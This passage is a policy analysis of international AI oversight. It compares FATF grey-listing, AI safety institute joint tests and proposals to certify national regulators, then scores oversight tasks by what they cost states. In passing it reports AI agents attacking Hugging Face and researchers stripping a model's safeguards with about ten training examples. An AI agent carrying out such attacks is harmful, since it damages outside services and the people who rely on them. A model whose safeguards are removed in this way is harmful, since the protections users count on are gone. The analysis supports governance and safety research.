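Comparisons between countries give better evidence. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that countries on FATF's list were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime, especially if they depended on international markets. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital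 inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Some of that fall may have been due to the problems that led to the listing, though they tried to control for this. Together, the two studies suggest that governments respond to listing largely because investors react to it.

Changes in the law are easier to measure than changes in behaviour. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) came closer to measuring behaviour in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, a study of the anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam with a technique that let managers admit to bribery without identifying themselves. After a tougher round of peer reviews began in 2010, bribery by firms from the convention's member countries fell relative to that of other foreign firms. The reviews carried no market penalty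 like that of the grey list, so peer review of enforcement may have some effect without one.

A broader study by Hoffman and co-authors (2022), which Trager and colleagues also cite, is less encouraging. It combined 224 studies of treaties and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Agreements on trade and finance were the exception. FATF works in finance, where a bad rating quickly costs a country money. No comparable group of investors yet reacts to a country's rating on AI safety.

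### What critics say about the ratings

A government can improve its ratings by passing laws that it barely enforces. FATF counts any law that takes effect by the end of the assessors' visit, which encourages countries to legislate shortly beforehand. It added ratings for outcomes to discourage this, but assessors still get much of their evidence of results from the government they are rating.

Governments also bargain over the consequences. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that their government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. His boast shows why a government might doubt that its rivals are judging it on the evidence, although Pakistan had real deficiencies and the listing may still have been right.

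The pressure also falls unevenly. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies and failed it in other areas too, but under FATF's rules these failures were too few to put it on the grey list. Even so, a listing harms a small economy more, because banks can avoid doing business there much more easily than in the United States. Wealthy countries can still be listed, as the United Arab Emirates was in 2022. To ease the burden on poor countries, FATF normally gives the least developed ones two years to improve before active review, twice the usual period.

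The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, the two countries least vulnerable to market pressure. Peer review would repeat FATF's weakness in a worse form if it shamed Kenya into writing an AI law but left American and Chinese testing unchanged.

### Reports and joint tests that already exist

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

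These reports resemble the self-assessment that begins a peer review, but companies write them, and no foreign officials question or rate the answers. The OECD does not audit the reports, so a reader can compare what two laboratories claim to do but cannot find out whether they do it.

Government testers have gone further by forming a network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, which also changed its mandate, according to CADE's *International network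 refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network has run at least three joint tests. The United States helped to lead the first, a trial in November 2024 on one of Meta's open-weight models. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm. Automated and human graders also differed in how reliably they judged the answers, so a score could depend on the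 grader.

In July 2025 the members published a test of AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The participants mainly wanted to find problems in the testing methods, so the results are a poor guide to how dangerous any model was.

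The United States seems to have reduced its involvement after the trial. UK AISI's list of nine participants in the test of agents does not include the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries without naming them.

Meanwhile, the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations at home by May 2026, some of unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

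Scale AI developed that benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the institute. A company executive told FedScoop that the benchmark's data had to stay out of circulation, so institutes have a good reason not to share everything, even with allies. They could still show a peer how they chose the questions, who graded the answers and what happened after a bad result.

Reviewers will need a common idea of what competent testing looks like. The network has started to develop one, although none of the joint tests assessed a country's rules.

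### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would add a penalty to peer review. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies whether a state has adopted minimum rules for civilian AI and can enforce them. The organization would not certify companies or models. Their sketch of the rules requires each state to license:

- frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations
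- companies that use more than a set amount of computing for training
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips

South Korea's A.X K1 would need a licence under these figures. The national regulator would examine the laboratory and act as a "firewall", so that international staff would see the regulator's work but not the model itself. A small state that couldn't afford such a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies. Military and intelligence projects under direct state authority would fall outside the scheme.

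Members would enforce certification by refusing imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to send those states advanced chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If the US aviation authority finds that a government falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

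Members might prefer not to punish a good customer. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate. They warn that the arrangement could collapse if a state with an important market left. Suppose a state exports AI products worth 10 units a year, and keeping its certificate costs 3. If members buy 60 per cent of those exports, leaving would cost it 6, so it stays. If a large member leaves and the share falls to 25 per cent, leaving would cost it only 2.5, so it has reason to leave too.

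Customs officers would also struggle to know what to stop at the border, because they can identify an aircraft and its operator but cannot tell which model wrote the software in a washing machine. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

The firewall also has a weakness, because people need to know what laboratories can do in order to set good standards, and that knowledge may be secret. If a laboratory secretly found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, its government might not want to tell the organization why the licensing threshold should fall. The proposal would let a state recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but rival states would probably suspect a trick.

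Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar scheme in which only states with certified rules could import advanced chips. He would build the agency from the institutes' network and later have it pilot data-centre inspections. American officials who fear that cooperation will "drift" into global governance could cite that plan as evidence.

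### How the proposal fares in Washington and Beijing

Certification would answer one American objection well, because American officials would examine American laboratories. It also needn't involve the UN, whose staff Washington distrusts. Trager and colleagues consider an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership as well as a UN agency.

But the United States would probably fail the test. In September 2026 it had no mandatory rules for testing frontier models, and the proposal depends on licences. Congress would have to pass the kind of law that the administration says protects established companies. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which could reinforce that suspicion. If Congress refused, members would have to block American AI products or admit that the rule didn't apply to the strongest state. Blocking them could provoke American tariffs, and many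 members rely on American models.

Washington might accept the aviation arrangement more readily because, under it, the United States judges other countries itself. Similarly, under the chip rule it issued in November 2026, officials reviewing a licence application will consider how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls. An American negotiator may ask what an international certificate would add. It would give Malaysia a known standard and perhaps a vote, but these would do little for the United States.

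China could meet a licensing standard more easily on paper, since it already requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. It would object to the rewards, because the proposal makes certification necessary but not sufficient for receiving advanced chips. China could take on the burden of certification and pass every review, and the United States could still refuse to sell it chips, which is China's main complaint.

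The two governments would also disagree about who should run the organization. Trager and colleagues offer ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names, as one model, but states that want more influence over ICANN often criticise it. China wants governments in charge under the UN. The proposal would reserve board seats for the most advanced states, which would suit both countries but not a government that already thinks those two have too much power.

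Neither country rejects peer review in principle. Both belong to FATF, which has evaluated them, and both have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The trade penalties are harder for them to accept, so a first AI review would do better without penalties.

### What a first AI peer review could look like

The network's members could start by reviewing one another, since they have already compared methods. They would assess governments, and discuss laboratories only as examples of how a government did its job. The standard could be based on results, leaving each state to choose its own laws.

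| Question | What the reviewers would see | What the state could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government hear of very large training runs before they start? | Dated notices from developers | Training methods and data |
| Does anyone outside the laboratory test the most capable models before release? | Test plans, dates and whether the model passed | Weights, test questions and the model's answers |
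| Can the government delay or withdraw a dangerous model? | The law, and cases in which officials used it | Legal advice on open cases |
| Does it learn quickly of serious incidents? | A log with times and actions taken | Victims' names, attack methods and classified systems |

A country would not do well on these questions just by having long AI laws. The American government suspended two Anthropic models within days in June 2026, so it would earn some credit on the third question, though reviewers might criticise the uncertain legal basis. China's registration system would help it on the second only if its testers looked for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content.

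Five officials from other members' institutes could spend two weeks in the country. They would read files on the government's premises, and the government would check their notes for secrets before they took them away. Most of the files would concern procedures, so export law should cause less trouble than it would for an inspector. A file on a biological test might still need a licence. The published report would contain the ratings, the recommendations, the government's reply and a list of what the reviewers could not see.

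The reviewers should choose the files. Suppose a government says that it tested all 20 frontier models released in its country, but it skipped four. If reviewers pick five at random, the chance that they miss all four is

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.28,

so they have about a 72 per cent chance of finding a gap. This works only for models the reviewers know about. Peer review would be unlikely to discover a secret training project, so an agreement that limits training would still need other checks.

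FATF's timetable would be much too slow for AI. An evaluation takes at least 18 months from first planning to the plenary. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of nearly five in that time, and by about 500 over a six-year cycle. An AI review would have to be shorter and more frequent, perhaps yearly, so it would have to cover fewer questions.

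China could take part without joining the network. Reviewers from countries that both China and the United States tolerate, such as Singapore, could assess the two over the same months, using the same questions, and publish both reports on the same day. Each government would learn something about how the other supervises its laboratories, but little that would help its own laboratories catch up.

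Members should agree in advance on what would count as a failure of the reviews. If nearly every country gets the top rating, or the same recommendation appears three times without any action, the reviews have probably become a formality. Other warning signs would be a growing share of blacked-out pages, reports that appear months late, and diplomats replacing engineers on the review teams. A serious incident in a highly rated country would test the ratings, so the agreement could require a new review within three months of the incident, by people who had not worked on the previous review.

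## Ranking oversight tasks by what they cost a state

The many tasks that states could delegate, including peer review and inspection, are hard to compare because they require a state to give up different things. Warning a rival about an accident may reveal a laboratory's weakness, but it gives no power to an international official. A scientific panel sees no secrets, but governments may have no right to edit what it publishes. Scoring every task on the same criteria gives a rough ranking, and a reader who disagrees with it can see which judgement produced it.

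### The scoring method

Each of ten tasks gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, for a total of 0 to 15. A higher score means a higher cost to a state with frontier laboratories, such as the United States or China.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets exposed | Public material only | Procedures or test methods | Unpublished abilities, plans or weaknesses | Weights, secret methods or classified sites within reach |
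| Independence of the body | No outside body | Acts only with members' agreement | Reaches its own findings | Can act over a member's objection |
| Binding force | None | Political promise or public pressure | Legal duty to give information or access | Orders about what a state may build |
| Difficulty of withdrawal | Can stop at little cost | Loses something useful or looks bad | Must give notice, or loses trade | Looks ready to break a security treaty |
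| Position against rivals | No effect | Rivals learn a little | Rivals can judge or narrow a lead | Can freeze or reverse a lead |

A task's cost depends heavily on its design, so each score applies to one particular version of the task. In the versions scored here, a panel like the UN's assesses published science, and an international organisation offers courses for officials. National institutes agree on test methods and jointly test released models, while governments warn each other of incidents directly. The review of national regulators carries no trade penalties. A treaty requires developers to report large training runs to a small international office and to let the office's staff test new models, but each state still decides whether a model goes on sale. Inspectors can enter data centres unless a council votes to stop them. A licensing board can refuse or halt a training run.

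| Task | Secrets | Independence | Binding force | Withdrawal | Position | Total | Total if secrets count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of officials | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing the science | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Common test methods | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint tests of released models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Incident warnings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
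| Review of national regulators | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Reports of large training runs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Tests before release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Inspection of data centres | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| Licensing or halting of training | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 16 |

The scores are judgements, and a careful reader could change many of them by a point. A state without frontier laboratories would score most tasks lower on secrets and position.

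### Two scores explained

Incident warnings score 2 for secrets because a useful warning has to describe what the model did and how to stop it, which may expose a security gap or an ability the laboratory has not announced. A message that only admitted an accident would score 1 but help the other side much less. Gomez and Machado suggest in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can design thresholds that identify the incidents needing cross-border cooperation. They would need to agree on what counts as an incident, including patterns of smaller ones, and know who holds which data at each stage. A clear threshold would also limit how much each side has to reveal about minor failures.

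The other scores for warnings are low. Independence is 0 because the two governments talk directly. Binding force is 1 because each has promised to communicate but faces no known penalty for silence. Withdrawal is also 1 because a government can stop answering but would look hostile if it did so in a crisis. Position is 0 because both sides benefit about equally from avoiding a war over an accident. A legal duty to notify would raise binding force to 2 and the total to 5. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident creates such a duty, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites it as a precedent in proposing cross-border reporting for high-risk models.

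Inspection of data centres scores 3 for secrets because inspectors may come close to weights, training methods and classified halls. It scores 3 for independence because a visit can go ahead over the host's objection under a voting rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It scores 2 for binding force because the state must admit the inspectors, but they can't tell it what to build. It scores 3 for withdrawal because rivals would suspect a state that expelled inspectors of preparing to cheat. It scores 2 for position because a visit helps a rival judge how much computing power the host has and how much more it has room to add.

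If the host instead has to agree to each visit and can cover sensitive equipment, independence falls to 1 and secrets to 2, for a total of 10. This limited inspection would burden the host about as much as a compulsory test of its newest model, though it might also find much less.

### Whether the order survives

Counting secrets double makes warnings tie with the review of regulators, and inspection tie with licensing, but it reverses no rankings. If w is the weight on secrets, warnings score 2 + 2w and the review scores 4 + w, so warnings score higher once w is greater than 2. Inspection scores 10 + 3w and licensing scores 12 + 2w, so inspection also scores higher once w is greater than 2. A government that counted secrets triple would therefore rather let foreigners review its regulator than tell them about its accidents.

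Differences of one point mean little. The gap between the review of regulators (5) and reports of training runs (9) is more reliable, because closing it would take four separate one-point changes.

Adding the scores also lets a low score on one criterion offset a high score on another. But a government that refuses any task scoring 3 on secrets will refuse inspection, however weak the inspectors' powers are.

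The table seems to slightly understate what a state would give up by accepting licensing, because it scores licensing alone. Licensing scores only 2 on secrets because a board could read an application without visiting anyone. But a state would gain little from an order to halt training in another country if nobody could check that the training had stopped. A real agreement would probably need inspections as well, and states would give up more than they would for either task alone.

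### Published views on what to internationalise

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe eight functions that international institutions could perform, from building scientific consensus to controlling chips, data and other inputs, but don't score their costs. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They treat self-reporting, including registration of training runs, as the least intrusive form, followed by reviews like FATF's and then inspections of data centres.

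This ranking treats reports of training runs as a greater burden on a state than reviews of regulators, because it considers more than intrusion. Reports require no laboratory visits, but a rival may learn from one that a laboratory has begun a run five times larger than its last, whereas a review mostly describes how officials work. The burden would be smaller if developers reported only to their own government and the international office learned only that the government had received the reports.

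Looking at benefits instead of costs, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examine nine areas of policy. They ask whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can exploit weaker rules elsewhere, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They find strong benefits from international work on five areas:

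- oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power
- the origin of online content
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- protocols for managing risk

The benefits of international governance are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, recommends governing these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

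Incident monitoring combines a low cost with a high benefit. Oversight of compute providers is harder to rank because it could require reports of training runs, which have a cost score of 9, or inspections, which score 13. "Model evaluations" could mean any of three tasks, with cost scores of 3, 3 and 10. Two governments could therefore both support international evaluations even if one of them refused to let anyone test a model before release.

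Belfield's five-phase plan comes closest to the order here. National institutes would test new models, then share data and methods. States would agree on safeguards at AI summits, check that companies followed them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Even the checks would start small, by confirming that companies had published the documents they promised. The main difference is that the plan begins with tests of new models, which score 10 here when an international office has a right to run them. A state gives up much less if its own institute runs them. The plan also relies on AI summits to harmonise national rules, which looks less promising since the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

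Some proposals go further than any task in the table. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. They think it would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits in every country, though it might erode national sovereignty. On this scale a monopoly would score the full 15, because laboratories would have to hand over their models and methods at the start. Less monitoring afterwards would do little to make up for a government's loss of its own frontier AI.

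Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) nevertheless proposes a treaty with authority to pause AI development if the risks are unacceptable. That authority scores 14 on this section's cost scale. A supporter could accept the score and reply that a catastrophe would do more harm.

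*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes almost the opposite view. It recommends that the United States concentrate on governing AI at home, in a form that other countries could later adopt. It predicts only narrow opportunities for international cooperation, and proposes relying on private governance organisations because they work across borders more easily than governments do.

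Robert Trager led the certification proposal for national regulators and also co-wrote the papers by Ho, Dennis and Emery-Xu, so agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Cost alone does not explain which tasks the United States accepted. In February 2026 it voted against the UN's scientific panel, whose task has a total cost of 2, but in September it agreed to set up a channel for incident warnings with China, which has a total cost of 4.

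The American representative urged the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The panel cannot do either, but its score may still be slightly too low, because AI is more entangled in geopolitical tensions than climate change is, as IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* points out. Adding a point for position would raise the panel's score to 3, which is still lower than the score for warnings.

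The table's weight on a body's independence may be too low for Washington. If that weight is v, the panel's cost score is 2v, while the warnings' score is 4 regardless of v. A government that more than doubled the weight would score the panel higher than the warnings. But the Trump administration also left the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would score only about 1 for independence because governments approve its summaries.

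The forum explains more of the US opposition. When the United States and China created the incident channel, they also began a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, which is partly an assessment of the science. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls this conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". So the United States was willing to discuss AI's dangers with its main rival, although it had voted against a UN panel that only assesses them. AP (2026) reports that in February the American representative promised to support "like-minded nations working together", which also suggests that she objected more to the setting than to cooperation.

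Other governments care about the forum and the sponsor too. The European Union welcomed the UN panel in February, but in November it objected to Russia's draft on the UN's role in AI discussions, according to EconoTimes. China voted for the panel and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to train officials, but it does not belong to the network of government testers. The United States belongs to that network but not to WAICO. Each government does some of the less demanding tasks in a group that it or its friends lead.

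Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions with different members. They see advantages in this, since a small coalition can move faster and some tasks don't need every state. They also warn that rivals may create competing bodies that undermine the existing ones. Competing bodies would be a problem for common test methods, because a Chinese and an American standard could each be sound and still give results that nobody could compare.

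Reciprocity also helps explain the difference between the panel and the channel. If the channel works, the United States will get warnings from China in return for its own. The UN panel offers the United States little that American scientists can't produce, and the panel's first brief was about an accident at an American company. The channel also leaves both countries free to build what they like. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

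The ranking fits the four most burdensome tasks better. Neither government has given an international body authority over any of them. President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to their own government, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But the lack of delegation is weak evidence for the ranking, because no one appears to have seriously offered either country reciprocal inspections.

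Tests before release are a partial exception. The UK AI Security Institute, a foreign government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Because the test was voluntary and the tester was an ally, binding force and withdrawal would each score 0 and position perhaps 1, which lowers the cost from 10 to 5. But a voluntary arrangement guarantees little. Anthropic reportedly left the same institute out of testing another model that September.

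### What the costs buy

A government should also ask how much harm a task could prevent. The benefit scores below run from 0 to 3 and assume that the task works and that governments act on what they learn. These scores are even less certain than the cost scores.

| Task | Cost | Benefit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of officials | 1 | 1 | Helps governments use tests and warnings |
| Assessing the science | 2 | 1 | May persuade governments of a danger sooner |
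| Common test methods | 3 | 1 | Lets states compare results |
| Joint tests of released models | 3 | 1 | Find weak safeguards, but after people have the model |
| Incident warnings | 4 | 2 | Limit damage and the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Review of national regulators | 5 | 2 | Exposes missing or careless testing |
| Reports of large training runs | 9 | 1 | Give governments time to prepare |
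| Tests before release | 10 | 2 | Find a danger while the developer can still fix it |
| Inspection of data centres | 13 | 1 alone, 3 with a limit on training | Shows whether states keep to the limit |
| Licensing or halting of training | 14 | 3 with inspections, 1 without | Can stop a dangerous model before it exists |

Among the tasks that could directly prevent serious harm, incident warnings seem to offer the most benefit for their cost. Inspections, licensing and reports of training runs seem to offer little if a state adopts only one of them, since each has a cost of at least 9 for a benefit of 1. Reports of training runs become more useful if testers can learn from them when to expect a new model.

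A state could join every oversight task that requires little sacrifice and still do very little about the pressure to race. Ho and colleagues match each function with the aims it could serve, and find that building scientific consensus and setting standards would not help to manage geopolitical risks. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a clear "yes" for that aim, and both are among the tasks that require the most sacrifice from a state.

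Oversight that demands more of states can still leave gaps. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A licence for very large training runs would not cover this change. Gomes favours safeguards in chips and an international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but these would bring back many of the burdens of inspection.

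The benefits of training officials are easy to underrate because they come later, but a warning about a dangerous AI agent is of little use to a ministry where nobody can act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends assessing each government's readiness and using the results to decide which skills to build first.

### What could move a task

A serious incident can make governments accept an obligation they had refused. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, states opened the early-notification convention for signature. The binding Convention on Nuclear Safety did not come into force until 1996, and it relies on lenient peer review. The accident quickly led states to agree on warnings, but not to accept foreign control of their reactors.

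The AI incident channel followed a similar pattern. The two governments agreed to it about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may have helped, although the governments had already decided in May to resume their dialogue. An incident can also make a government share less. In June 2026, American officials responded to a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards by cutting off foreign access to two models.

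Better verification would mainly reduce the score for secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it possible, now or in the near future, to check how much computing power there is, where it is and whether it is used to train AI models or run them. If such methods reduced the secrets score for inspection from 3 to 1, the total would still be 11. Inspectors could still come even if the host objected, and a government that dislikes this would have little reason to change its mind.

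For licensing, the state of the race matters more. If the American lead disappeared, a limit would no longer preserve an advantage, and the position score might fall from 3 to 1. The total of 12 would still be high, but the remaining objections would concern authority and trust, which negotiators can do more to address.

A state would give up less by sharing pre-release tests if its national law were stronger. If Congress required such tests, American officials could send the international office a pass or a fail without giving its staff access to the model. The scores for secrets and position might each fall by a point, bringing the total to 8. The office would have to trust the American testers, so this would work best after peer reviewers had looked at how the testers work.

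A task's score can also rise after a state has joined. If a trade agreement made common test methods the default rule, the scores for binding force and withdrawal could both rise to 2, doubling the total from 3 to 6. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, while today's are extensive. He offers this as encouragement, but a government that fears the same growth in AI oversight should score the version it expects in ten years as well as the current proposal.
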